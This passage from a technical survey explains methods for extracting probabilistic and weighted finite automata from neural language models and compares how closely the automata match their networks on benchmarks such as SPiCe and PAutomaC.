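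*A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) extends the algorithm to any equivalence relation between distributions, so users can choose which differences matter. For example, two distributions can count as equivalent if they rank the symbols in the same order, or if they have the same set of r most likely symbols. In an example with a five-state PDFA, quantisation with κ = 2 keeps all five states, comparing rankings leaves four, and comparing only the most likely symbol leaves three.

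The smallest of these automata is enough for some purposes. One method of detecting anomalies in computer logs flags a sequence if any of its symbols is not among the r symbols to which a model assigns the highest probabilities. Two models that are equivalent under the top-r relation flag the same sequences, even if their probabilities differ.

Quantisation alone may put 0 and 0.05 in the same interval, although a symbol with probability zero is impossible. For large language models with restricted output, *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) therefore combines quantisation with the condition that equivalent distributions allow the same symbols. Comparing only the allowed symbols gives states that carry the same information as the DFAs that Bhattamishra and colleagues learn for the truncated support.

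### How many samples an equivalence test needs

The 2023 paper by Mayr and colleagues also chooses the number of samples in each equivalence test so as to give a statistical guarantee. For the i-th test, the algorithm draws at least

(i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

strings from a chosen distribution. Here ε is the acceptable share of strings on which the PDFA and the network are not equivalent, and δ is the acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a PDFA with a larger share. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first test needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154. The number rises because each test is another opportunity to accept a bad PDFA by chance. The formula limits the risk to δ/2 in the first test, δ/4 in the second and so on, and these risks add up to at most δ.

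This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct". It does not limit how wrong the PDFA can be on the remaining 1% of strings, and it applies only to the distribution from which the test strings came. If the test strings were random sequences of symbols, for example, we learn little from the guarantee about how accurate the PDFA is on the strings that the network usually generates.

### When the learner finishes

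Carrasco and colleagues prove that an L*-style learner with an equivalence relation always finishes if the prefixes form finitely many classes and equivalence queries are exact. It then returns the smallest PDFA equivalent to the network. They also prove that there are finitely many classes exactly when an equivalent PDFA exists, so the learner finds one whenever one exists.

Even with quantisation, there can be infinitely many classes. There are finitely many combinations of intervals, but the intervals of equivalent prefixes must also match after every continuation. In the rotating distribution from earlier, the stopping probability keeps moving between 0 and 0.75 without repeating. With κ = 2, the sequence of intervals never becomes periodic either, so there are infinitely many classes and the learner never finishes.

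Carrasco and colleagues show that when matching allows a tolerance, a suitable PDFA can exist even if the prefixes cannot be divided into finitely many groups whose members all match each other. Suppose the probability of another a is 0.4 after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on a's, with growing gaps, and 0.6 after every other number. With a tolerance of t = 0.15, a one-state PDFA that always continues with probability 0.5 is suitable because it is always within 0.1 of the true probability.

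But no two of the prefixes with probability 0.4 can share a group. For example, adding an a to the prefix a gives another prefix with probability 0.4, while adding an a to aa gives one with probability 0.6. This difference of 0.2 exceeds the tolerance. Because the gaps all have different lengths, some continuation separates every other pair in the same way. A method that only groups mutually matching prefixes therefore needs infinitely many states, although one state would be enough.

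Quantisation does not solve this problem at the same accuracy. To guarantee an error of at most 0.15, κ must be at least 7, which puts 0.4 and 0.6 in different intervals and again gives infinitely many classes. With κ = 3, both values lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so one state is enough, but the error is only guaranteed to be at most 1/3. Equivalence relations make the learner's goal precise and its result unique, but a learner that uses them can still miss a small PDFA that would be accurate enough.

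### Learning from whole-string probabilities

Some systems reveal the probability of a complete string but not the next-token distributions. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) reconstructs the next-token probabilities in this case. The algorithm arranges the queried strings in a tree, with one node for each prefix. The probability of stopping at the root is known exactly because it is the probability of the empty string. The algorithm divides the remaining probability among the symbols in proportion to the total probability of the queried strings that begin with each symbol. It then repeats this at the nodes further down.

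In the even-number PDFA from earlier, the true probability of an a at the start is 0.2. The estimate depends on the length of the queried strings:

| Longest string queried | Estimated probability of a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.137 |
| 6 | 0.178 |

The first estimate is zero because the string a has an odd number of a's and therefore probability zero. Baumgartner and Verwer prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the tree grows. Until then, the algorithm may underestimate the probability of reaching a node and so overestimate the probability of stopping there, sometimes to above one. One can extend the tree until this no longer happens, or cap the stopping probability below one. With the cap, some queried strings no longer have exactly the right probability.

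To obtain a small PDFA, the algorithm merges nodes as long as no queried string's probability changes by more than a limit μ. This controls the error for whole strings, unlike the tolerance of Weiss and colleagues. But μ limits absolute error, so it barely constrains improbable strings. Baumgartner and Verwer set μ to 0.0001 in their experiments. In the two-source example, every string of 12 or more a's has a probability below this limit, so a PDFA that gave them all probability zero would still meet it.

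The equivalence test has the same weakness. The algorithm accepts a PDFA if the probability it assigns to each of 10,000 random strings is within μ of the correct value. With a large alphabet, a random string usually has a tiny probability under both models, so even a poor PDFA can pass.

### Exact learning with weights that allow division

*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) compares prefixes exactly, without a tolerance or intervals. Its table contains the values of whole strings, as a Hankel matrix does, and two prefixes match if one row is an exact multiple of the other. For a probability distribution, matching prefixes appear to have the same residual.

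For the source that always continues with probability 1/2, the row for ε begins with 1/2 and 1/4, and the row for a begins with 1/4 and 1/8. The second row is half the first, so both prefixes share one state. The algorithm divides the sum of the second row by the sum of the first, which gives a transition weight of 1/2. The resulting automaton has an initial weight of 1/2, a loop of weight 1/2 and a stopping weight of 1. This is the globally normalised automaton from earlier, and the rescaling described there turns it into a PDFA.

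The method uses division but not subtraction, so it also works for the semiring that replaces addition with the maximum, where the linear algebra behind spectral extraction is unavailable. Pasti and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns a minimal deterministic automaton if the target has one and equivalence queries are exact. The running time is at most of order N⁵M²k² for N states, k symbols and counterexamples of length up to M.

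The algorithm is less suitable for trained networks because it compares rows exactly. In the two-source example, no row is an exact multiple of another, so the algorithm never stops adding states. A network trained on data from a small PDFA causes the same problem, because slight errors in its probabilities are enough to make every row different. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one may have to learn from a simplified version of the model.

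### Unreliable answers and nested structure

Other recent extensions of L*-style learning mostly use yes-or-no verdicts. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* considers a large language model that sometimes answers membership queries incorrectly. The errors are persistent, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer each time, so a majority vote over repeated queries does not help. The paper presents an algorithm for learning DFAs under these conditions, but it assumes that the counterexamples are valid.

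Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extend learning from finite automata to visibly pushdown grammars. These grammars can describe nesting of any depth, such as matched brackets, provided that each symbol shows whether it opens or closes a level. An earlier algorithm for learning them needed access to a recurrent network's internal state for its equivalence test. Da Silva and Yovine instead test equivalence by randomly sampling trees that represent the nested structure, so their method also works for transformers.

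The earlier algorithm also queried the network only on well-formed sequences, so it could not detect errors on malformed ones. The new method samples trees that include malformed sequences and estimates how far the network departs from a visibly pushdown grammar. It uses only yes-or-no answers, so the grammars it learns contain no probabilities.

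## How is an automaton built from a network's hidden states, or fitted to its distribution?

Spectral extraction and query learning evaluate the network on strings that the algorithm chooses, and the number of strings grows with the alphabet. This is manageable for a few symbols but not for tens of thousands of words. One way to reduce the work is to record the network's behavior on ordinary text and group the recordings into states. Another is to fix the automaton's states and transitions in advance and compute only the weights. Hidden states can also make query learning more efficient by guiding the search for counterexamples.

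### Clustering and counting

The early method for extracting DFAs clustered a network's hidden states and kept the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. A weighted version keeps all the transitions, together with their frequencies. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, apply this idea to recurrent networks that classify text. After each word, such a network outputs a probability for every label, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The procedure has three steps:

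1. Run the network on the training texts and record the label probabilities after every word.
2. Group these label distributions with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Each cluster becomes a state, and the average label distribution in the cluster provides the state's final weights, one for each label.
3. For each word, count how often the network moves from one cluster to another when it reads that word. Dividing each row of counts by its sum gives the word's transition matrix.

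The method clusters the network's outputs rather than its hidden vectors, so it can merge prefixes that the network treats differently later. Suppose a network accepts strings of a's whose length is a multiple of three. It rejects both a and aa, so they fall into the same cluster. From this cluster, another a leads to acceptance about half the time. The resulting automaton accepts aaa with probability 1/4 instead of 1, and it accepts long strings with probability near 1/3 regardless of their length. L* avoids this error because it also compares the network's outputs on continuations of the prefixes.

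### Missing transitions

With a large vocabulary, most transitions never occur in the training texts. One of Wei and colleagues' two data sets, a collection of news titles, has 205,927 words in total and 20,317 different ones. Because a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), they estimate that the median word occurs only about twice. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two rows of its transition matrix, so with 40 states at least 38 of the 40 rows are empty.

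If empty rows stay at zero, one rare word can reduce the value of a whole sentence to zero for every label. Filling them with equal probabilities avoids this but ignores the word's meaning. Wei and colleagues instead fill an empty row i with a weighted average of the word's counts in all other rows. Row k gets the weight e^(−distance), where the distance is between the average label distributions of states i and k. They also observe that many words leave the network's output almost unchanged, so the automaton follows the filled-in transitions with probability β and otherwise stays in its current state.

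In their example with three states, a word has the counts (1, 3, 0) in row 1, (1, 1, 0) in row 2 and none in row 3. If state 1 has twice the weight of state 2, the combined counts are 2 × (1, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0), or (0.3, 0.7, 0) after normalising. With β = 0.5, row 3 becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

A further adjustment, meant to preserve context, replaces every transition matrix E with αI + (1 − α)E, where I is the identity matrix, so that the automaton stays in its current state with an extra probability α. This gives the automaton a weak form of memory. With α = 0.4, about 0.6% (0.6 × 0.4⁵) of the running vector comes unchanged from the update five words earlier.

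Finally, they add modified copies of the training texts, in which they replace some words with near-synonyms and others with a symbol for an unknown word. This produces more transitions to count. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeat the experiments and add a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. The other data set contains Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except that the first three are alternative ways to fill empty rows:

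| Method | Same label, news | Divergence, news | Same label, comments | Divergence, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Borrowed transitions | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| Context adjustment | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Modified texts | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

Borrowing transitions accounts for most of the improvement. The context adjustment makes the automaton choose the network's label slightly more often but makes its probabilities less accurate, so it is a poor choice when the probabilities matter. The whole extraction took about a minute and a half for the news titles and five minutes for the comments.

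The 2023 paper also uses the matrices to explain the network. Two words with similar matrices change the network's predictions in similar ways, even if their ordinary meanings differ.

### A classifier is not a distribution over strings

In these automata, as in Rabin's, each row of each word's matrix sums to one. The value of a sentence is the probability of a label given that sentence. For each sentence, the label probabilities sum to one, so the total over all sentences is infinite.

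Such an automaton is not enough to compute how likely a toxic comment is, because it contains no information about how often people write each comment. One could combine it with a PFA that generates comments. The product of the two automata assigns each comment its probability multiplied by its probability of being toxic, and the sum of these weights over all comments is the probability that a comment is toxic.

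The same counting method can also produce a language model. One would record next-token distributions instead of label distributions, and multiply each row of a token's matrix by the probability of that token in the row's state:

weight from q to r on σ = p(σ | q) × E(σ)(q, r)

Here p(σ | q) is the average next-token probability in cluster q, and the average probability of the end symbol is the stopping weight. If no rows are empty, the outgoing and stopping weights at each state sum to one, as a PFA requires. The earlier problem remains, since two prefixes can have the same next-token distribution but different residuals.

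### Training a network so that its states cluster

Clustering hidden vectors can separate such prefixes if the vectors form clear groups. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) train small Elman networks with a penalty on large changes in the hidden state, to encourage the states to form separate groups. They then cluster the states with k-means. If a cluster has conflicting transitions for the same symbol, they train a simple classifier to split it.

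The result is a transducer, an automaton that outputs a string as it reads one. On held-out words, the transducers were better at producing inflected forms than two classical learning algorithms in 21 of the 22 languages with reported results. They were much less accurate at converting spelling to pronunciation, getting at most 60% of words correct in any language. When a network that reads from left to right reaches the c in "cat" or "cent", it has not yet read the letter that determines whether the c sounds like k or s.

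Missing transitions were a problem here too, so Ginn and colleagues also ran their networks on extra, artificially generated strings. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation data sets. The transducers can also be hard to inspect. The one for Cebuano inflection has 280 states, while an equally accurate one built by hand has 30. The transducers have no weights, and Ginn and colleagues note that probabilistic outputs would require changes to the method.

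### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) uses hidden vectors differently. Its method is a version of L* for general WFAs, which Balle and Mohri developed in 2015. The table contains string values, as a Hankel matrix does. It is closed when the row for every extended prefix is a linear combination of rows already in the table, whereas ordinary L* requires the row to equal one of them. Two prefixes are enough for the two-source example because its Hankel matrix has rank 2.

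The algorithm ignores singular values below a threshold to allow for noise in the network's values. If the search returns the same counterexample more than once, the algorithm lowers the threshold, because the automaton is evidently too coarse to account for the counterexample.

The difficult step is finding a counterexample. Each string produces a hidden vector in the network and a running vector in the current WFA. Okudono and colleagues fit a function p that predicts the running vector from the hidden vector. They fit it on the strings examined so far, using Gaussian process regression, which draws a smooth curve through known points. The search uses p to check whether two strings are similar in ways that matter to the automaton, which distances between raw hidden vectors may not show.

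The search keeps a queue of candidate strings and starts with the empty string:

1. Take the most promising candidate h. If the network's value and the WFA's value differ by at least a tolerance e, return h as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, check whether p is consistent with the strings examined so far, and refit it if not.
3. Count how many examined strings p places close to h. If there are more than M, treat this region as explored and do not extend h.
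4. If there are at most M, add every one-symbol extension of h to the queue. The priority depends on how far h lies from the nearest examined string, so that the search favours unexplored regions.

Two running vectors x and y of an automaton with n states are "close" if the sum of βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² is below e²/n, where βᵢ is the stopping weight of state i. If the string ends there, the values they give then differ by less than e. However, a difference in a state with a small stopping weight adds little to the sum, even if it leads to large differences later.

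If the queue becomes empty, the algorithm accepts the WFA. This may never happen, because p can keep placing new strings in unexplored regions. The algorithm therefore also stops when the best candidate has more than 20 symbols, the maximum length in the training data. Acceptance does not prove that the models agree.

The test networks were trained to imitate random WFAs with 4 to 15 symbols and 10 to 20 states. For networks trained on all kinds of strings, the method's mean squared error was 0.00044 with M = 5. Trying strings in order of length achieved 0.00042 in about the same time. The learned map helped more when the training strings followed a restricted pattern, in which each symbol could appear in only one block. The simple search then spent time on strings unlike any in the training data, where the network's outputs are arbitrary. With 15 symbols, most runs came close to the time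 limit of 10,000 seconds.

### A test on balanced parentheses

Okudono and colleagues also chose a function that no WFA can compute. Its inputs are strings of digits and parentheses. A string with unbalanced parentheses has the value 0, and a balanced one has the value 1 − (1/2)ᴺ, where N is its maximum nesting depth. For example, ((3)(7)) has depth two and the value 3/4. Computing this function for every string requires tracking unlimited depth.

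The search, applied to a network trained on this function, extracted a WFA that handles parentheses of depth one when M = 5 and one that handles depth two when M = 15. A more thorough search thus gives a better approximation, but each finite automaton handles parentheses only up to some depth. Removing very small weights made it possible to read the rule directly from the state diagram. The ten digits also had similar transition matrices, as expected, because the function treats all digits alike.

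The extracted WFAs in the random-automaton experiments were about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks ran on a graphics processor. But the method suits networks that output scores between 0 and 1 better than it suits language models. The experiments used e = 0.05, and a language model can give at most 20 strings a probability that high. In the two-source example, a one-state WFA with the value 5/8 × 0.35ⁿ for n a's is never wrong by more than about 0.01, so the search would accept it. Yet its values sum to 0.96 rather than 1, and it gives the string of ten a's about one-fourteenth of its true probability. The method also doesn't prevent negative values.

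Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud proposed a related method in a 2025 workshop paper, *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*. It would replace the regression with a partition of the hidden states, and refine the partition whenever its prediction for a string differs from the network's output. They have not yet implemented or tested the method.

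### Fitting weights to a fixed structure

Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, start from a deterministic automaton without weights. It may list the things people say when setting an alarm, for example, or have one state for each recent word history, like an n-gram model. The task is to find the weights that bring the automaton as close as possible to a source model, which can be a neural network. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

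D(p ‖ q) = sum over all strings w of p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p is the source and q is the automaton. The divergence is the average amount by which the automaton's loss on the source's strings exceeds the source's own loss. It is infinite if the automaton assigns zero probability to a string the source can generate, so the automaton's structure must allow every string the source can generate.

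Because the automaton is deterministic, each prefix leads to one state, and the divergence splits into a separate term for each state. Let c(x, q) be the expected number of times that the source produces the symbol x, or the end symbol, while the automaton is in state q. The best weight for x at q is simply its share of the total:

c(x, q) / (sum of c(y, q) over all symbols y and the end symbol)

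We can also fit a one-state automaton to the two-source distribution by matching the average number of a's. This average is 1 for the source half and 1/3 for the source quarter, or 2/3 overall. Every string ends once, so the best probability of another a is (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.4, and the automaton gives a string of n a's the probability 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ. These probabilities sum to exactly one. The fitted automaton is less accurate for the empty string than the one-state automaton from the spectral algorithm, but more accurate for long strings. For ten a's, it underestimates the probability by a factor of about 4, compared with 11 for the spectral automaton.

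If the source is a finite automaton, one can calculate the counts exactly from a product automaton. For a neural network, Suresh and colleagues estimate them from sampled strings. They follow each sample through the automaton and, at every step, add the network's whole next-token distribution to the current state's counts. Training an ordinary n-gram model on the same samples would count only the sampled token at each step.

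### Failure transitions

An automaton for a large vocabulary cannot store a transition for every word at every state. Instead, it can use failure transitions, which it follows without reading a symbol when the current state has no transition for the next word. For instance, the state for "new york" might have transitions only for "city" and "times". For any other word, the automaton falls back to the state for "york" and uses the probabilities there, rescaled so that the probabilities of all words after "new york" still sum to one.

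With failure transitions, changing a probability at "york" also changes the predictions of every state that falls back to it, so dividing counts no longer gives the best weights in general. The quantity to maximise at each state is one concave function minus another. The algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current estimate, which leaves a concave problem that is easy to solve. It repeats this from each new estimate and converges to a point that no small change improves, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. The weights form a valid distribution at every step.

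### What the fitted automata achieve

Suresh and colleagues tested this on English broadcast news with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word; a model that guesses uniformly among k words has a perplexity of k. The automata in the first four rows below after the network are trigram models with about two million n-grams:

| Model | Perplexity on test text |
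|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 60.5 |
| Trigram model trained on the original text | 144.4 |
| Trigram model trained on the network's samples | 151.8 |
| Fitted to the network, structure from the original text | 140.8 |
| Fitted to the network, structure from the network's samples | 143.9 |

Fitting works better than training on samples, but the best automaton recovers only 3.6 points of the 84-point perplexity gap between the ordinary trigram model and the network. Better weights would not help much, since the same structure fitted directly to the test text still has a perplexity of 121.1. A much larger trigram structure, with 11 million n-grams taken from the test text, reached 81 when fitted to the network. That structure is unusable in practice because building it requires knowing which word sequences will occur, but the result supports the paper's conclusion that the main limitation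 is the choice of structure.

A modest gain can still be useful, for example in phone keyboards, which need small, fast models. Privacy may prevent a company from collecting what people type, but phones can train a network jointly without sharing their texts, and a server can then convert the network into an automaton for the keyboard.

### Access, alphabet size and validity

| | Clustering (Wei and colleagues) | Regression (Okudono and colleagues) | Fitting (Suresh and colleagues) |
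|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | outputs after each prefix of sample texts | string values and hidden vectors for chosen strings | samples and next-token distributions |
| Alphabet in experiments | about 20,000 words | 4 to 15 symbols | about 32,000 words |
| Who sets the states | user chooses their number | algorithm finds them | user chooses the whole structure |
| Distribution over strings? | no, label probabilities | not guaranteed | always |

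Fitting is therefore the natural choice for a language model with a large vocabulary, if a suitable structure is available. Fitting and clustering outputs both work for transformers without modification. The regression method needs a hidden vector that summarises the prefix, which a transformer does not have. Agarwal and colleagues rewrite the attention step of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network that keeps running totals, then apply spectral extraction. But these totals depend on the vector at the last position, so they must be recomputed for each new prefix.

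### Hidden Markov models as the fixed structure

Recent work on large language models often fits a hidden Markov model instead of a deterministic automaton, so what each state represents is learned in training. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a model with h states and V tokens has h² transition probabilities and hV emission probabilities. With 4,000 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 216 million parameters. A general WFA would need 800 billion because it has a separate transition matrix for each token.

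Such a model is a valid distribution, but its predictions may barely depend on the preceding text. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fitted a hidden Markov model to GPT-2 large. Its next-word prediction after "they fired the coach after just one" barely changed when "employee" replaced "coach". The paper therefore uses the language model to encode the prefix. A small trained layer converts the language model's hidden vector into a probability for each state of the hidden Markov model, which then predicts the continuation. This reduced the perplexity of continuations by roughly 10–15%.

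For any one prefix, the continuation model is still a PFA, so the probability that the text will satisfy a condition given by a DFA can still be computed exactly. But the combined system is no longer a single automaton, because the network produces new state probabilities after every token, and these need not match the ones the hidden Markov model would have reached by itself.

Another option is to fit a narrower distribution. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) trains a hidden Markov model only on a language model's answers to mathematics problems. The training data came from sampling 2,000 prefixes from a set of such problems and generating 500 tokens for each, 1,000 times over, for about a billion tokens in total. The paper reports that deliberately overfitting the hidden Markov model to this data gave better control over the language model's reasoning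 on the same kind of problem.

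## How closely do extracted automata match their networks?

Each extraction method controls a different kind of error, so comparing them fairly requires a single measure. The choice of measure matters because an automaton can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Measures of closeness

Suppose a network gives the next-token probabilities below after some prefix, and two automata, "sharp" and "close", try to match them:

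| | a | b | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| network | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| sharp | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| close | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The common measures disagree about which automaton is better:

| Measure | Perfect match | sharp | close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain (top two tokens) | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
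| Perplexity | 2.80 | 4.67 | 2.89 |
| Largest next-token difference | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The word error rate is the percentage of prefixes for which the automaton's most likely next token differs from the network's.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the top k tokens of the network and the automaton. It adds up the network's probabilities for the automaton's top k tokens, dividing the i-th one by log₂(i + 1) so that higher-ranked tokens count more. It then divides this sum by the same sum for the network's own top k. The automaton "close" ranks b before a, so its sum is 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 = 0.615. The network's sum is 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 = 0.689, and the ratio is 0.89.

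Perplexity here measures how well each model predicts tokens that the network generates. It equals the network's own perplexity, 2.80, times the exponential of the divergence.

Word error rate and NDCG use only the order in which the automaton ranks the tokens. Both give "sharp" a perfect score, although it gives b only a fifth of the probability it should have. In the two-source example, the string is always more likely to end than to continue. A one-state PDFA that continues with probability 0.01 therefore also gets a perfect score on both metrics, although its strings contain 0.01 a's on average instead of 0.67.

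Weiss and colleagues chose these two measures anyway, because perplexity requires probabilities and a spectrally extracted automaton may not define any. Most published comparisons therefore measure how well automata reproduce a network's ranking of tokens more than how well they reproduce its probabilities.

### A comparison on small LSTMs

In their 2019 experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps. The networks were small even for the time, with two layers and 20 to 100 hidden units. The researchers built automata from each network using their own PDFA learner, spectral extraction, n-gram modeling, and ALERGIA, which builds a PDFA from a sample of strings by merging states whose continuations have similar frequencies.

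Ten of the networks learned data sets from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The methods received different amounts of information:

- The n-gram models and ALERGIA used five million sampled strings. The n-gram models looked back at most five symbols.
- Spectral extraction used 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes, or 750 of each for SPiCe 14.
- The PDFA learner had the limits described earlier, 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes.

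Running times were closer. For SPiCe 14, the n-gram models took 0.7 hours, the PDFA learner 0.8, ALERGIA 1.2 and spectral extraction 2.4. The word error rates on 2,000 new strings from each network were:

| Data set | Symbols | PDFA learner | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 35.3% |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 41.9% |
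| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 67.9% |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 63.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 68.7% |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 62.6% | 80.1% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 50.1% |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 81.0% |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 64.1% |

The PDFA learner clearly outperforms the other methods on SPiCe 1 to 3, which Weiss and colleagues describe as small synthetic languages. These are also the data sets for which they changed the learner's settings. With the standard tolerance, it produced a one-state PDFA for SPiCe 1 with a word error rate of 37.6%, the same as ALERGIA's. Spectral extraction and the n-gram models also had an advantage, since the table gives their best results from many ranks and six window sizes, respectively.

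From SPiCe 4 onwards, the n-gram models perform best on every data set, usually by a wide margin. These data sets include real-world data from natural language (SPiCe 4), software (SPiCe 6) and biology (SPiCe 10), as Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues report in *TAYSIR Competition* (2023).

An n-gram model is a PDFA, so these results do not rule out automata that match such networks. On SPiCe 14, an automaton that uses only the last five symbols picks the same most likely next token as the LSTM 92% of the time. But its table has more than 125,000 entries, far too many for a person to inspect. The learned PDFA, with 4,999 states, is not readable either.

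Weiss and colleagues attribute the strength of n-gram models to the local structure of many languages, in which the last few symbols are usually enough for a good prediction. How the automata handle unfamiliar prefixes probably matters too. When the learned PDFA reaches a transition that its table does not cover, it moves to a state that merely looks similar and may remain in the wrong states for a long time. An n-gram model's state depends only on its window, so an unusual symbol stops affecting it after at most five more symbols.

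### Languages that need a longer memory

To test cases where a fixed window is not enough, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs on three small PDFAs. One cycles through nine states regardless of which symbols it reads. The more likely next symbol is 0 in six of the states and 1 in the other three. To predict well, a model has to track its position in the cycle, which depends on the length of the whole prefix. Another PDFA has a cycle of five states, and the third has four states that record whether the number of 0s so far is odd or even, and likewise for the 1s.

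The n-gram models and ALERGIA used 500,000 samples here, and spectral extraction used 250 prefixes and 250 suffixes. The table gives word error rates, with the number of states in brackets:

| Language | PDFA learner | Spectral | n-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine-state cycle | 0% (9) | 0% (80) | 12.9% | 0.4% (56) |
| five-state cycle | 0% (5) | 0.2% (49) | 12.0% | 2.3% (25) |
| odd and even counts | 0% (4) | 0% (44) | 18.9% | 2.0% (47) |

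The PDFA learner recovered all three structures, but its probabilities were accurate only to within the tolerance of 0.1. A word error rate of zero does not rule out errors of this size.

Spectral extraction predicted equally well on the nine-state cycle, but its best-scoring automaton had 80 states. By the rank theorem, a WFA needs at most nine states for this distribution. The trained LSTM only approximates the distribution, and the extra states presumably reproduce some of the network's small errors. They make the automaton much harder to read.

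The n-gram models still do better than blind guessing. On the nine-state cycle, always predicting 0 would be wrong about a third of the time, so the last five symbols must contain some information about the position. On the language of odd and even counts, the n-gram model has a high NDCG of 0.991 despite its word error rate of 18.9%, because the two symbols have similar probabilities (0.525 and 0.425) and ranking them in the wrong order lowers the NDCG for that prefix by less than 5%.

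Weiss and colleagues obtained similar results on probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages from 1982. The PDFA learner recovered every structure, each with two to five states, in about a minute per language. Spectral extraction got at most 0.7% of predictions wrong, while the n-gram models got up to 16.5% wrong.

### Sixty-two data sets

Eyraud and Ayache tested spectral extraction on a much larger collection. It contains 14 SPiCe data sets and the 48 artificial ones mentioned earlier, which come from a competition called PAutomaC. The networks had two layers of 400 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with about two million parameters in the recurrent part. Each automaton faced 1,000 strings sampled from its network, and the results below are the best over all the ranks and table sizes they tried:

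| | 48 PAutomaC data sets | 14 SPiCe data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate below 20% | 21 | 0 |
| NDCG above 0.9 | 36 | 0 |
| Lowest word error rate | 0% | 22% |
| Highest word error rate | 77% | 83% |

Eyraud and Ayache conclude that the automata are good approximations of the networks. That is fair for most of the PAutomaC results, as measured by NDCG, but not for the SPiCe results. On more than half of the SPiCe data sets, the automaton's most likely next symbol differed from the network's after more than 70% of prefixes.

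The two measures also diverge on some of the artificial problems. On PAutomaC 24, the NDCG rounds to 1.0, yet the word error rate is 24%. The network must often have given its leading symbols almost equal probabilities, so a tiny error could change their order. The word error rate can therefore exaggerate a mismatch as well as hide one.

For comparison, Eyraud and Ayache trained n-gram models on strings from each network totaling more than ten million symbols. On the PAutomaC data, the spectral automaton had the better NDCG on 28 of the 48 problems but the better word error rate on only 23. The n-gram models' word error rate averaged 24%, compared with 26% for the spectral automata. On the SPiCe data, the n-gram models were clearly stronger overall, especially when the alphabet was large.

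Results on individual datasets differed widely from the average. On PAutomaC 41, the spectral automaton was wrong on 4.5% of predictions and the n-gram model on 15.8%. On PAutomaC 34, the figures were 77% and 40%. Eyraud and Ayache counted six such failures and found no obvious cause. The failures were not limited to one type of source model, as the data came from a mix of PDFAs, PFAs and hidden Markov models. These models all had many states and a large alphabet, so the table of queried strings may have been too small, but extraction succeeded on other datasets with the same features.

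A finite-state source therefore does not guarantee a close match. Extraction has succeeded reliably only with sources that have few states and symbols, and results are mixed for larger random sources.

How closely an extracted automaton matches its network depends on the network as well as the data. On SPiCe 2, spectral extraction had a word error rate of 26% with the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained, which had 50 hidden units per layer, and 54% with the larger network of Eyraud and Ayache. The experiments differ in other details, but both used the same basic algorithm and reported the best result from many ranks. The error rate for one network may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another trained on the same task.

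The automata were not always much smaller than the networks. A WFA with n states and k symbols has kn² + 2n weights. With 175 states, about the average best rank, it has roughly 610,000 weights for 20 symbols and about two million for 66 symbols. The recurrent part of the network also has about two million.

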